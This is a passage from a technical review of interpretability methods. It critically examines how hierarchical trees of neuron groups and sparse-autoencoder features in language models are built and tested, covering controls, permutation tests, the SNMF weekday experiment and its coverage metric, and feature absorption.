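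For image networks, researchers can also generate held-out inputs from the label. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, give each proposed label to an image generator and measure how often the new pictures strongly activate the neuron. One neuron's top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the coats activated it 98% of the time, and pictures of the beards 26%. In the second-to-last layer of the classifier ResNet-50, the average rate was 86% with their labels and 58% with the best earlier method. Some of this gain is automatic, because they also use the activation rate to remove bad labels. The check also can't detect a label that is too narrow. If a group responds to every weekday, inputs generated from "Monday" will activate it reliably.

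### Coherence and abstraction

Passing the prediction test shows that a merge is *coherent*, meaning that one label fits the merged group. The weekday question also requires *abstraction*, meaning that the label is broader than each child's label. A merge can easily be coherent without being abstract, as with neurons A and B in the previous section, which both already detected days.

One can measure abstraction with a taxonomy such as WordNet, a database that links English nouns to their hypernyms (broader terms). The depth of a term is its number of steps below the root. If the parent's label $\ell_P$ lies on the path from every child's label $\ell_i$ to the root, the rise in abstraction is

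$$\text{rise}=\min_i\big[\text{depth}(\ell_i)-\text{depth}(\ell_P)\big]$$

Suppose a taxonomy runs from "thing" at depth 0 through "time", "day" and "weekday" to "Monday" and "Tuesday" at depth 4. If the labeller calls the union of Monday and Tuesday "weekday", the rise is 1. If a Monday neuron is merged with one that already detects days, and the labeller calls the union "day", the rise is 0. Taking the minimum is useful here because it reflects that the parent is no broader than one of its children.

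A larger rise doesn't mean a better label, because any two nouns in this taxonomy share the ancestor "thing". Even "Monday" and "Python" could get a rise of 4. The coherence score penalizes labels that are too broad. A label that applies to every input has perfect recall, but if the group is active on 1% of tokens, the label's precision is 1% and its F1 is about 0.02. A good parent label therefore needs both a rise of at least 1 and a high coherence score.

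Depth is a rough measure, because one step can be a small generalisation in one branch and a large one in another. Many useful labels, such as "words that mean outdated", also have no entry. Blinded judges can compare labels like these. They would see the labels of a child and its parent as A and B, in random order, without knowing whether the pair came from the tree or from a control merge. They would then answer two questions: is every A a B, and is every B an A? For "Monday" and "weekday", the answers are yes and no. Two yeses mean that the labels are equivalent, and two noes mean that neither is a broader term for the other.

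Language-model judges shouldn't replace the prediction test. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model whether the tokens shared by two features captured what the features had in common. It answered yes in 38% of cases where a rule described the shared tokens well and in 37% of cases where no rule did.

### Controls from easy to hard

What a high score shows depends on the merges one compares it with. For a merge of Monday and Tuesday, the controls could look like this:

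| Control | Example | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| **Random groups** | two sets of neurons from anywhere in the network | any two sets would do as well |
| **Matched groups** | Monday + Python, if they have the same size, layer and firing rate | size, layer or firing rate explains the score |
| **Close groups that aren't siblings** | Monday + Saturday | closeness alone explains the score |

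Beating random groups shows only that neurons with similar activations usually fit one label better than neurons picked at random. The program merged the Monday and Tuesday neurons because their activations were alike, so this result is to be expected. A plain list of each neuron's nearest neighbours, with no tree, would pass the same test.

Joining two random sets of neurons is also a flawed control because each set is probably hard to label even before the merge. The sibling merge then scores better because its children are coherent, whether or not the parent forms a broader concept. A fairer control keeps one sibling and replaces the other with a different group from the tree.

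The replacement should come from the same layer, because layers differ in what they represent, and it should have the same number of neurons. It also needs a similar *firing rate*, the share of inputs on which it is active. A label that accepts everything has an F1 of $2r/(1+r)$ for a merged group active on a share $r$ of inputs, which is 0.67 for a group active on half of all inputs and 0.02 for one active on 1%. Matching the children's firing rates may not be enough, since siblings often overlap, which makes their union smaller, so the merged groups should also have similar firing rates.

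Even perfectly matched groups will usually be much further apart than siblings, so siblings keep the advantage of being more similar. Removing that advantage requires groups that are close together but that the tree didn't merge. Exact matches on distance can be hard to find, because the program always merges the closest pair, but pairs that are almost as close are common. The "ruby" neuron in an earlier section only narrowly joined the programming languages, so merging it with the gemstones would be a good control.

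If siblings do no better than near misses, the distances may still carry information about concepts, but this tree adds nothing to them. For example, Monday and Saturday both fit under "day of the week", even if the tree puts them in separate groups for working days and weekend days. If such pairs are as easy to name as siblings, that split isn't what makes a merge easy to name.

### A permutation test

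Suppose a sibling merge scores 0.70 for coherence. To see how unusual this is, one can make 999 matched unions, give each a label by the same procedure, and count how many score at least 0.70. If 19 do, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{w+1}=\frac{19+1}{999+1}=\frac{20}{1000}=0.02$$

where $b$ is the number of controls that score at least as high and $w$ is the number of controls. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact. The added 1 counts the sibling merge itself, which is one of the 1,000 merges under comparison.

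Leaving out the 1 would hardly change the p-value here, since 19/999 is about 0.019. But if no control reached the score, leaving it out would make the p-value zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that listing every possible permutation could never give zero, so sampling a few of them can't justify a p-value of zero. With the 1 included, the smallest possible p-value from 999 controls is 0.001.

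The p-value calculation assumes that if the tree made no difference, the sibling merge would be as likely as any of its controls to get the highest score. Random groups break this assumption for reasons unrelated to concepts, so a tiny p-value against them means little. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. The same p-value of 0.02 could arise whether the controls averaged 0.68 or 0.40, but the difference would be impressive only in the second case. A report should therefore give both the p-value and the effect size.

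### Many merges in one tree

A tree contains many merges, and testing them all produces false positives. If 100 merges have no real effect, about two will have a p-value of 0.02 or less. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such p-value would be 87%. Someone who tested 100 merges and showed only the best two could make a meaningless tree look convincing.

Nested merges aren't independent. The group of all four days contains the group of working days, so an accidental theme in the smaller group can raise the score of the larger one. The expected number of false positives is still two, but they tend to occur together on one branch. One tree might have none, while another might have eight that look like a well-organised region of concepts.

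The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common correction for multiple tests. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$. It counts the first $k$ results as significant. With 100 merges and $\alpha=0.05$, a single good merge would need a p-value of at most 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 controls. The basic guarantee assumes independent tests, so it is poorly suited to nested merges.

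A simpler option is to test the whole tree once, by shuffling the leaves among its positions and averaging the score over all merges. Repeating this 999 times gives control trees with the same nesting as the real one. Leaves should change places only with others of similar size, layer and firing rate. The result shows whether the tree as a whole scores better than an arbitrary arrangement of the same leaves, but not which merges are good. This is still one of the easier controls to beat, since most shuffled siblings will be far apart.

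Wu and colleagues found a way to test each merge on the same data used to build the tree. Their program picks each merge $M$ at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(-d(M)/\tau)$, instead of always merging the closest pair. Here $d(M)$ is the distance between the two groups and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. Because these probabilities are known, the researchers can correct each p-value for the earlier merges. They then divide the permitted error rate among the merges to estimate the number of clusters while limiting the chance of overestimating it.

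This test answers a different question from the weekday one. Its null hypothesis is that all members of the two groups have the same underlying average, so a small p-value is evidence against the merge. Neurons for Monday and Tuesday do differ, so with enough data the test should reject their merge. But they may have a good parent concept, because a parent needs children that differ and still have something in common. The method also assumes that the clustered items are independent and have normally distributed noise, an assumption that neurons in one network don't meet.

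### The local-specialization study

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) set an early precedent for controls of this kind in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They asked whether image classifiers contain groups of neurons that specialise in part of the task without being trained to.

They first turned each network into a graph in which every neuron is a point. In one version, the strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. In another, it is the squared correlation of the ranks of their activations. They then used *spectral clustering*, which looks for groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with strong links inside and weak links between them. It approximately minimises

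$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\overline{X_i})}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i,\overline{X_i})$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$, and $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strengths of all links at each of its members. The researchers used 16 groups for small networks and 32 for large ones, and divided any group that spanned several layers into one part per layer.

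They compared each part with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. To measure importance, they switched off the neurons and recorded the drop in accuracy. To measure coherence, they recorded how much this drop varied between image classes, since switching off a group that specialises in dogs should reduce accuracy most on the dog class. They also measured coherence with feature visualization, generating one image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible and using the total activation as the score. Neurons that detect related things should be easier to activate together.

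With 19 controls, a single group can't get a p-value below $1/20=0.05$, so Hod and colleagues combined the groups in each network. If $p_i$ is the rank of group $i$ among its controls, as a fraction between 0 and 1, their Fisher statistic is $-\frac1n\sum_i\ln p_i$. It is about 0.98 if the groups are no different from random sets, and higher if unusually many groups rank near the top. They also report an effect size, the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is a group's score and $\mu$ is the average score of its controls. A value of 1 means no difference, and a group that scored 1.5 times its controls' average would get 1.2.

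These are some of the results for VGG networks, a family of image classifiers, with clustering across the whole network:

| Network and type of link | Measure | Fisher statistic | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG-16, weights** | accuracy drop | 2.54 | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 1.21 |
| **VGG-16, weights** | variation between classes | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| **Smaller VGG, weights** | accuracy drop | 1.50 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.68 |
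| **Smaller VGG, activations** | visualization score | 2.34 | 6 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 1.33 |

The third row shows why a p-value isn't enough. The p-value was tiny because unusually many groups in the smaller network were very important, but a typical group was *less* important than a random set. The visualization scores were more consistent. They were significant in most networks, but not in small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. The groups rarely specialised in particular classes, and in VGG-16 they did so less than random sets did.

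Hod and colleagues acknowledge that groups of near-duplicate neurons could also produce high scores. They argue that duplication isn't the whole explanation, because clustering by weights did about as well as clustering by activations, which should find duplicates more easily. They also trained networks without two techniques that encourage duplication, but the published figures for those networks are the same in the ablation results as in the visualization results. This looks like a copying error and makes the argument hard to assess. Their controls match size and layer but not how strongly neurons usually activate, so neurons with large activations could raise the visualization score without detecting related things.

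The study tested the groups in a single flat set produced by spectral clustering. The researchers didn't merge any of these groups or compare a group with narrower ones. They also say their approach isn't designed to identify what a group does or how groups are related.

### Tests of parents in 2026

More recent work does look at parents and children, but often without controls. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder whose features form a tree, and uses example trees to illustrate that parents have more general meanings than their children. It also reports that features with the same parent are active together less than 3% of the time. This suggests the children are distinct, but unrelated features would also rarely be active together. Shafran and colleagues merged neuron groups for single weekdays, and the next section covers their results.

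Two other studies from 2026 compared parents with controls, although neither made its parents by merging sibling groups. Zhang and colleagues looked for each SAE feature's parent among the other features, choosing the smallest one that was active on at least 70% of the same tokens. They wrote a rule for each, and required the parent's rule to accept the child's tokens and the child's rule to reject the parent's other tokens. These requirements test abstraction as well as coherence.

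The result depended heavily on how broad the parent was. Of 40 pairs in which the parent was active on less than 1% of tokens, 28 passed. For example, features for Reuters and for CNN had a parent for news media. When the parent was active on 1 to 10% of tokens, 12 of 37 pairs passed, and above 10% only one of 37 did. Since 87% of the children had a parent in the broadest category, most of the parent-child relations in these SAEs probably don't link a broader concept to a narrower one it covers.

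No control pair passed, but this isn't decisive because the controls differed from the real parents in closeness to the child as well as in meaning. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the real parents because they covered the child. Each control replaced the parent with another feature of the same size, and that feature's rule accepted only 2% of the child's tokens on average. A harder control would be a feature of the same size that is also active on most of the child's tokens. The parents' rules were also far from complete. In the narrowest category, they accepted 81% of the child's tokens but only 35% of the parent's other tokens, so many of the rules described the child better than the rest of the parent.

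In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started from families of words in WordNet, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". They measured whether SAEs of the small language model Pythia-160m had a direction that matched the whole family better than other directions matched its individual words. Their theory predicted how this difference should vary between families. Across 50 families, the correlations testing this prediction were −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11, both in the predicted direction.

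They then applied the whole analysis, without further changes, to new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. As controls, they replaced the words in each family with words from other families, keeping the family's size where possible. Both correlations had the smallest p-value that 500 random draws allow, $1/501\approx0.002$. Another version of the measure in layer 11 failed the same test, with a p-value of 0.108, so passing was not automatic.

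The researchers also report that an earlier, preregistered measure failed. They had required a correlation of −0.6 or lower but got +0.41, mostly because larger families behaved differently from smaller ones. This illustrates why controls need to match size. The later controls match size but, as the researchers acknowledge, don't jointly match word frequency, the length of the SAE's directions, depth in WordNet and similarity of wording.

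The last experiment by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues comes closest to separating a parent from its children. They added a family's direction to the model's activations in layer 6 and measured how much this favoured the family's category word in the output. The median shift in the model's raw output scores was 0.0523, compared with about zero for a random direction. Adding a child's direction gave the same median shift. They therefore attribute the effect to the family as a whole and not to a separate parent direction.

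## Merging groups of neurons in language models

Shafran and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on the weekday question. Their paper circulated in 2025 as *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* and appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, under the title given in the first section. They found features for single days of the week in a language model, merged them step by step, and amplified the neurons involved to see which words became more likely. In a wider experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, they measured how far merged features promote the same words as the features they were made from.

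### Factorizing the activations

*Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization* (SNMF) starts from a table $A$ of activations, with one row for each neuron in an MLP layer and one column for each token in a collection of text. It approximates the table by the product of two smaller ones:

$$A\approx ZY,\qquad A\in\mathbb R^{m\times n},\quad Z\in\mathbb R^{m\times k},\quad Y\in\mathbb R_{\ge 0}^{k\times n}$$

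Here $m$ is the number of neurons, $n$ the number of tokens and $k$ the number of features, which the researcher chooses. Each column of $Z$ is a feature, written as a list of weights on neurons. Each column of $Y$ gives the amount of every feature in one token. These amounts can't be negative, so the method must build each token's activations by adding features, never subtracting them. Earlier researchers who applied this constraint to images got recognisable parts, such as eyes and noses. The "semi" means that $Z$ can contain negative numbers, which are necessary because many MLP activations are negative.

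Shafran and colleagues fill both tables with random numbers and then alternate two updates that Ding, Li and Jordan published in 2010:

$$Z\leftarrow AY^\top(YY^\top)^{-1},\qquad\quad Y\leftarrow Y\odot\sqrt{\frac{(Z^\top A)^{+}+(Z^\top Z)^{-}\,Y}{(Z^\top A)^{-}+(Z^\top Z)^{+}\,Y}}$$

The first is ordinary least squares. In the second, $+$ and $-$ give the sizes of a table's positive and negative entries, and the multiplication, division and square root work entry by entry. An entry of $Y$ increases if increasing it would reduce the error, and decreases if decreasing it would. The program multiplies each entry by a positive factor, so the entry never changes sign.

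A sparsity rule keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each feature by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 MLP neurons per layer, this leaves about 92 neurons per feature. For the much smaller GPT-2 models, the researchers kept 5%. A neuron can belong to many of these groups at once, so a word like "ruby" is not a problem at this stage.

Decent evidence suggests that the features are meaningful before any merging. For each feature, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the text where the feature was strongest, then five new sentences to match the description and five on unrelated topics. With $k=100$, more than 75% of the features were more similar to the activations on the matching sentences than to those on the unrelated ones. A vague description could pass this test, so the steering results are stronger evidence. Shafran and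 colleagues added a feature to the studied model's activations and let the model continue the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini judged that SNMF features pushed the text towards their described concept better than SAE features did in every layer tested. Both tests covered only flat sets of features, not the parent features formed by merging.

### Factorizing the features again

To get parents, the researchers apply the same method to the table of features. They start with 400 features and reduce them to 200, then 100, then 50:

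$$A\approx Z_0Y_0,\qquad Z_0\approx Z_1Y_1,\qquad Z_1\approx Z_2Y_2,\qquad Z_2\approx Z_3Y_3$$

$Z_0$ holds the 400 narrowest features and $Z_3$ the 50 broadest. The table $Y_1$ gives the amount of each of the 200 features in $Z_1$ that goes into each of the 400 in $Z_0$. If the amount exceeds a threshold, the researchers draw an edge from parent to child. Finally they adjust all the levels together by gradient descent to minimise

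$$\tfrac12\,\lVert A-Z_3Y_3Y_2Y_1Y_0\rVert_F^2$$

which is half the total squared error when the 50 broadest features have to reproduce the original activations through the whole chain. To label a feature at level $i$, they multiply $Y_i\cdots Y_1Y_0$, which links it back to the tokens, and read the text where it is strongest.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, one active for any day of the week, one for "Monday" and one for "Tuesday". The Monday feature has weights (2, 1, 0) on them and the Tuesday feature has (2, 0, 1). If the method replaces both features with a single parent, the least-squares answer is their average, (2, 0.5, 0.5). The shared neuron keeps its full weight, while the other two lose half of theirs. If all seven days were merged this way, each day's own neuron would keep only a seventh of its weight, and a sparsity rule that removed these weak weights would leave only the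 neuron for any day.

Averaging two features has no benefit if they share no neurons. For example, if the Monday feature is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the Python feature is (0, 0, 0, 2), the best single parent is a copy of the Monday feature, which leaves Python unrepresented. Agglomerative clustering, by contrast, has to merge everything eventually. It also gives each child only one parent, whereas here a child can draw on several, so the result is a tree only where the threshold leaves one edge per child.

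### The weekday tree

For the weekday experiment, a language model wrote 200 sentences about units of time, with each day of the week and each month appearing in at least ten. Shafran and colleagues chose this topic because earlier work had found that GPT-2's representations of the days form a circle, with each day near the next. They ran the recursive factorization on activations from GPT-2 Small (2019).

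The published tree starts with features for individual days. Above them are features for the middle and the end of the week, and then one for "day of week". The weekend feature is strongest on text with "Saturday", "Sunday" or "weekend". This is the kind of parent that the weekday question is about, and the program formed it without being given a list of days to group.

The sentences made such parents easier to find, though. The prompt asked for "plenty of both broad and specific terms", so the text gave features the word "weekend" to respond to. All the text was about time, so almost any merge would have produced a time concept. The researchers labelled the parents using the same text that had produced them, and don't say how many merges had no sensible label.

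The additional trees come from more general text and include parents for dining and music. In one tree, the children differ in meaning and share only their grammar, so their parent is coherent but is a different kind of parent from "weekday". Shafran and colleagues say they selected these trees by hand from a larger pool. All of the trees come from the network's first layer, where the researchers hypothesize that activations mix fewer concepts and are easier to take apart.

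### Shared and exclusive neurons

More interesting than the tree is how the day features overlap. For each feature, the researchers marked the neurons with the largest weights, giving a table $\bar Z$ of ones and zeros, and counted the neurons that each pair of features had in common:

$$M=\bar Z^\top\bar Z$$

The features for the seven days of the week shared many neurons with one another and few with randomly chosen features. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays, and the weekdays also formed a group. Each day's feature also included neurons found in none of the other days' features. The features had this pattern before any were merged, so the second factorization can't have created it.

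Shafran and colleagues then tested the neurons in GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the words "I think that", amplified one set of neurons at a time, and recorded the change in the *logit* of each day's name. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. One set contained the neurons shared by all seven day features, and each of the other seven sets contained the neurons exclusive to one day.

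The first two columns below are their results. The last two are sums of those results, to illustrate what would happen if the effects added up.

| Token | Shared neurons | The day's own exclusive neurons | All seven exclusive sets, summed | Shared plus all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | +5.8 | +2.0 | −8.4 | −2.6 |
| **Tuesday** | +5.7 | +0.5 | −9.7 | −4.0 |
| **Wednesday** | +5.4 | +2.5 | −4.5 | +0.9 |
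| **Thursday** | +5.8 | +4.5 | −6.1 | −0.3 |
| **Friday** | +6.0 | +1.3 | −7.6 | −1.6 |
| **Saturday** | +5.4 | +2.4 | −9.5 | −4.1 |
| **Sunday** | +4.7 | +2.6 | −5.4 | −0.7 |

The shared neurons raise the logit of every day by a similar amount, between 4.7 and 6.0. If the logits of all other tokens did not change, a rise of 4.7 would multiply a token's odds by about 110. Each day's exclusive neurons raise the logit of that day and lower those of the other days in 40 of 42 cases. In the two exceptions, Thursday's neurons raise "Wednesday" by 0.6 and Saturday's raise "Sunday" by 0.7.

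The neurons that the children share seem to represent the broad concept, while the neurons exclusive to each child mostly distinguish one day from another. Shafran and colleagues call the concept "weekday", but "day of the week" is more accurate because it includes the weekend. This resembles the join from the section on merged groups, where the parent depended only on the neurons that both children had in common.

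It also means that how the children are pooled matters a great deal. If the effects add, amplifying the union of the seven exclusive sets would make every day less likely to follow, with falls of between 4.5 and 9.7, and adding the shared neurons would prevent the fall only for "Wednesday". Averaging the exclusive sets, by taking one seventh of each, and adding the shared neurons at full strength would instead raise every day by between 3.9 and 4.9, which makes a good general day feature. The recursive factorization behaves more like the average.

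Together, the shared neurons and the exclusive neurons of two siblings, Monday and Tuesday, would raise "Monday" by 4.5, "Tuesday" by 5.4, and the other days by between 1.1 and 2.8. This group represents days in general, with a strong preference for those two. These figures are rough sums because later layers respond nonlinearly. They also leave out neurons shared by some days but not all, such as those specific to the weekend.

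The experiment's most important gap is that the published results cover only the names of days. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so a rise of 5.8 for "Monday" is informative only if other tokens rose less. The shared neurons may also raise "January", or any capitalised word that could follow "that", in which case "day of the week" would be too narrow a label. The comparison between days avoids this problem, since Thursday's exclusive neurons clearly favour "Thursday" over every other day, whatever happens to the rest of the vocabulary.

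The researchers also didn't compare the shared neurons with an equal number of random neurons, or with the neurons that seven unrelated features happen to share. They found the shared neurons by comparing the seven day features directly, not by looking inside the "day of week" parent. The published tree comes from GPT-2 Small, while the amplification comes from GPT-2 Large. The parent plausibly consists mostly of the shared neurons, as in the invented case with three neurons, but the researchers don't report checking this.

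### The coverage test

Weekdays are only one family of concepts, tested in two old models, and could be a lucky choice, especially since they are so regular. Shafran and colleagues ran a broader test on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They asked GPT-4o for 50 random nouns, such as "car", and looked up concepts related to each noun in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, wrote five sentences for each related concept, for a total of 873.

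They factorized the activations on these sentences into 500 features and those features into 200 parents. A feature counted as a parent's child if it made up at least 2.5% of the parent's total weight, over twelve times an equal share. The test used every parent with two or more children.

The researchers added each feature to the model by itself while it processed 20 fixed prompts, and listed the tokens whose logits rose most. If $T_{10}(c)$ is the set of the ten tokens that child $c$ raises most, and $T_{50}(P)$ the fifty that parent $P$ raises most, then

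$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\big|\,T_{50}(P)\cap\bigcup_c T_{10}(c)\,\big|}{\big|\bigcup_c T_{10}(c)\big|}\qquad\qquad \text{diversity}=1-\frac{\big|\bigcap_c T_{10}(c)\big|}{\big|\bigcup_c T_{10}(c)\big|}$$

Coverage is the share of the children's tokens that the parent also promotes. Suppose a parent promotes fifty tokens and its two children promote ten each, with no overlap between the children. If nine of the children's twenty tokens are among the parent's fifty, coverage is 0.45 and diversity is 1. The researchers also calculated coverage for each child separately and averaged the results.

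| | Llama-3.1-8B (93 parents) | Random pairing | Gemma-2-2B (67 parents) | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| **Diversity** | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| **Average coverage per child** | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Chance can't explain the gap, because the standard deviations of coverage are 0.20 and 0.18, and with this many parents the averages are accurate to about 0.02. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies are "systematic properties of the MLP activation space, not artifacts of the SNMF decomposition".

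### How much of the coverage is built in

That conclusion goes well beyond what the test can support, mainly because the method makes parents *in order to* reproduce their children. It chooses $Z_1$ so that $Z_1Y_1$ comes as close as possible to $Z_0$. Since an MLP multiplies its neuron activations by the fixed weights $W_2$, a child that is roughly a sum of parents has a direct output that is roughly the same sum of theirs:

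$$z_c\approx\sum_P y_{Pc}\,z_P\quad\Longrightarrow\quad W_2z_c\approx\sum_P y_{Pc}\,W_2z_P$$

We should therefore expect some resemblance between the words that parent and child promote, because of the arithmetic. It isn't guaranteed, because a child may draw on several parents and later layers can change the effect. A random feature has no such tie to the children, so we would expect its coverage to be near zero. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of fifty would contain about 0.04% of the children's tokens. The random pairings scored 5%, presumably because some tokens are easy for many features to promote.

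It isn't entirely clear what the random pairings were, either. According to the text, the researchers replaced the true parents with unrelated features, but the table's caption describes keeping each parent and giving it randomly chosen children. Neither version includes an arbitrary union, the relevant control for the weekday question.

An arbitrary union could do very well on this test. Suppose two unrelated features, one for fruit and one for web addresses, each raise ten tokens of their own by 4 and move every other token up or down by less than 1. If effects add, the average of the two features raises all twenty of those tokens by more than 1.5 and no other token by as much as 1. All twenty are then in the parent's top fifty, so coverage and diversity are both 1, even though nobody could name the parent. The real parents scored 0.46. Until someone measures the coverage of averages like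 this one in the same models, that score can't show that siblings merge into better concepts than unrelated features do.

The two supporting measures add little. Shafran and colleagues use the average coverage per child to check that a parent's score doesn't come from just one of its children. But when the children's lists have the same length and hardly overlap, this average nearly equals the overall coverage. If a parent promotes all ten of one child's tokens and none of the other's ten, its coverage is 10/20, or 0.5, and its average per child is (1 + 0)/2, also 0.5. The lowest coverage among a parent's children would have shown whether the score came from just one of them.

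Diversity counts only tokens that every child promotes, so a parent with two identical children and one unrelated child gets a perfect score. The random pairings also score 1.00, so a high score shows only that the children's lists aren't all alike, which is true of unrelated features too.

Coverage is also fairly low in absolute terms. In Gemma-2-2B, parents miss 63% of their children's leading tokens, even though fifty tokens are counted for each parent and only ten for each child. The researchers' summary that parents "consistently cover" the union of their children's effects is generous. Only 93 of the 200 parents in Llama and 67 of the 200 in Gemma had two or more children, so more than half of the parents in each model merged nothing under the 2.5% rule. As noted earlier, the method has no reason to merge features without common neurons. Leaving those features unmerged may be a strength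 of the method, but it means the coverage figures describe the parts of the layer where a hierarchy was easiest to find.

The choice of data is another problem. ConceptNet links concepts by named relations, and the description of this test lists four: one thing has another, is part of it, is a substance in it, or is a member of it. These are mostly part-whole relations, like that of a tyre to a car, whereas "weekday" belongs to a taxonomy. The mixture is uncertain, because the description of the general text behind the hand-picked trees, also 873 sentences, mentions "TypeOf" relations as well. The sentences also describe the relation itself, so several sets of sentences about different car parts will all mention cars. The text therefore already contains a broad theme with narrower ones inside it, and any method that looks for recurring patterns has a good chance of finding it.

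Nobody labelled the parents in this test or asked whether a person would recognise them, so it isn't known whether they match the nouns at all. At five sentences per concept, the 873 sentences cover about 175 related concepts, so 200 parents were enough to give each concept its own parent. Some parents may stand for a single related concept, such as tyres, with children for different words or contexts in which tyres come up. Zhang and colleagues, whose broadest parents nearly always failed their test, recommend reporting a parent's size along with any hierarchy, which the coverage test doesn't do.

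Two checks could support the claim that the hierarchy isn't an artifact. An easy one is to shuffle each neuron's activations among the tokens independently and run the whole procedure again. This keeps each neuron's range of activations but destroys any tendency of neurons to be active together, so any coverage that remains must come from the method. The other is to repeat the factorization from different random starts. Shafran and colleagues note that SNMF can settle on different solutions and that they didn't compare ways of starting it, so some parents may appear in one run and not in the next.

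I think the weekday experiment, though small, is the better evidence for their claim. The day features overlapped before the merge, and amplifying the shared neurons had an effect that the factorization was not fitted to produce.

### Later work on shared neurons

No one seems to have independently replicated the tree, the weekday interventions or the coverage test. The nearest follow-up comes from the same laboratory. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) used SNMF features to erase 18 topics, such as Harry Potter, from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each topic, they removed the directions of its features from the MLP weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic dropped to about 44% in both models, where guessing would give 25%.

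If related concepts share neurons, erasing one should damage the others, and it did. On questions about similar topics, such as other fantasy novels, Gemma was right 69.9% of the time after the SNMF edit, compared with 87.6% after a control edit that only added noise to the vectors for certain tokens. But two other erasure methods, which don't select groups of neurons by factorization, left it at 70.9% and 72.4%. The damage is therefore consistent with shared neurons but isn't good evidence for them. Suslik and colleagues also didn't test the parents themselves.

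*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives a more independent hint. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. The researchers approximated each transcoder feature with four MLP neurons. In many cases, they report, one neuron matched the feature closely and the other three described the wider cluster it belonged to. This would repeat the weekday pattern, with a specific neuron alongside more general ones. However, the researchers found this by reading examples, and their automated evaluations didn't detect it.

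*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the weekday work, takes a different view of broad concepts. It divided the running vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and main directions of variation. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others a whole theme, such as films. Neighbouring regions tended to have related meanings, and a broad concept such as emotions spanned several of them.

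In that account, a broad concept is a neighbourhood closer to a union of its narrower parts than to a core they share. Both accounts can be right, since one concerns the neurons that write to the running vector and the other concerns where the vector ends up. When the space was divided more finely, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow and tied to particular tokens, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. The number of regions needed to split a theme into narrower concepts therefore depends on the model, and trees built with the same settings for both models could have their "weekday" levels at quite different heights.

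## Trees built from sparse autoencoder features

The features of a small SAE tend to cover whole themes, while a larger SAE has room for features that respond to particular words. Several research groups have therefore built trees from SAE features, with broad features as parents and narrow ones as children. Two side effects of SAE training, feature splitting and feature absorption, make it hard to say whether the child features together make up the parent's concept.

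### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* turns one broad feature of a small SAE into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for periods, commas and question marks. The parent and its children belong to different SAEs, and the children need not cover exactly what the parent covered. If the larger SAE has no feature for semicolons, the children together cover less than the parent. The two SAEs may also differ for reasons unrelated to size, since separate training runs rarely find exactly the same features.

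In *feature absorption*, the broad feature remains but is inactive on some inputs it should cover. In an example from *Tree SAE*, a feature for female names is active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because a "Lily" feature is active instead. *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, by Li and Ren, gives a similar example in which a narrower feature is active on "short" in place of the feature for words that start with "S".

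Absorption results from the sparsity that makes SAEs readable. Suppose a model's activations on "Lily" are the sum of a direction $g$ that all female names share and a direction $s$ that only "Lily" has. An SAE with one feature for $g$ and another for $s$ needs both to be active to reproduce the sum. If the second feature points along $g+s$ instead, it can reproduce the sum alone. The error is zero in both cases, but training penalises or limits the number of active features, so it favours the second version, where the general feature is inactive on "Lily".

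The "Lily" feature and the female-name feature are then never active together, so a tree built from overlap would place them far apart. Similarly, if a weekday feature doesn't activate on "Monday" because a narrower feature does, it would look like a bad parent for the narrower feature, even if the language model represents weekdays well.

### Clustering the features afterwards

The simplest way to build a tree is to cluster a trained SAE's features without changing the SAE. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this with features from two neighbouring layers of a Gemma model, about 65,000 per layer. To find features about biology, they first compared activations on a biology textbook with activations on history and geology textbooks, which gave a shortlist of 30,000 features. An automated judge then checked whether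 each feature's description fitted the sentences that activated it, and whether the feature belonged to biology.

They built what they call an "abstraction tree" from the features that remained:
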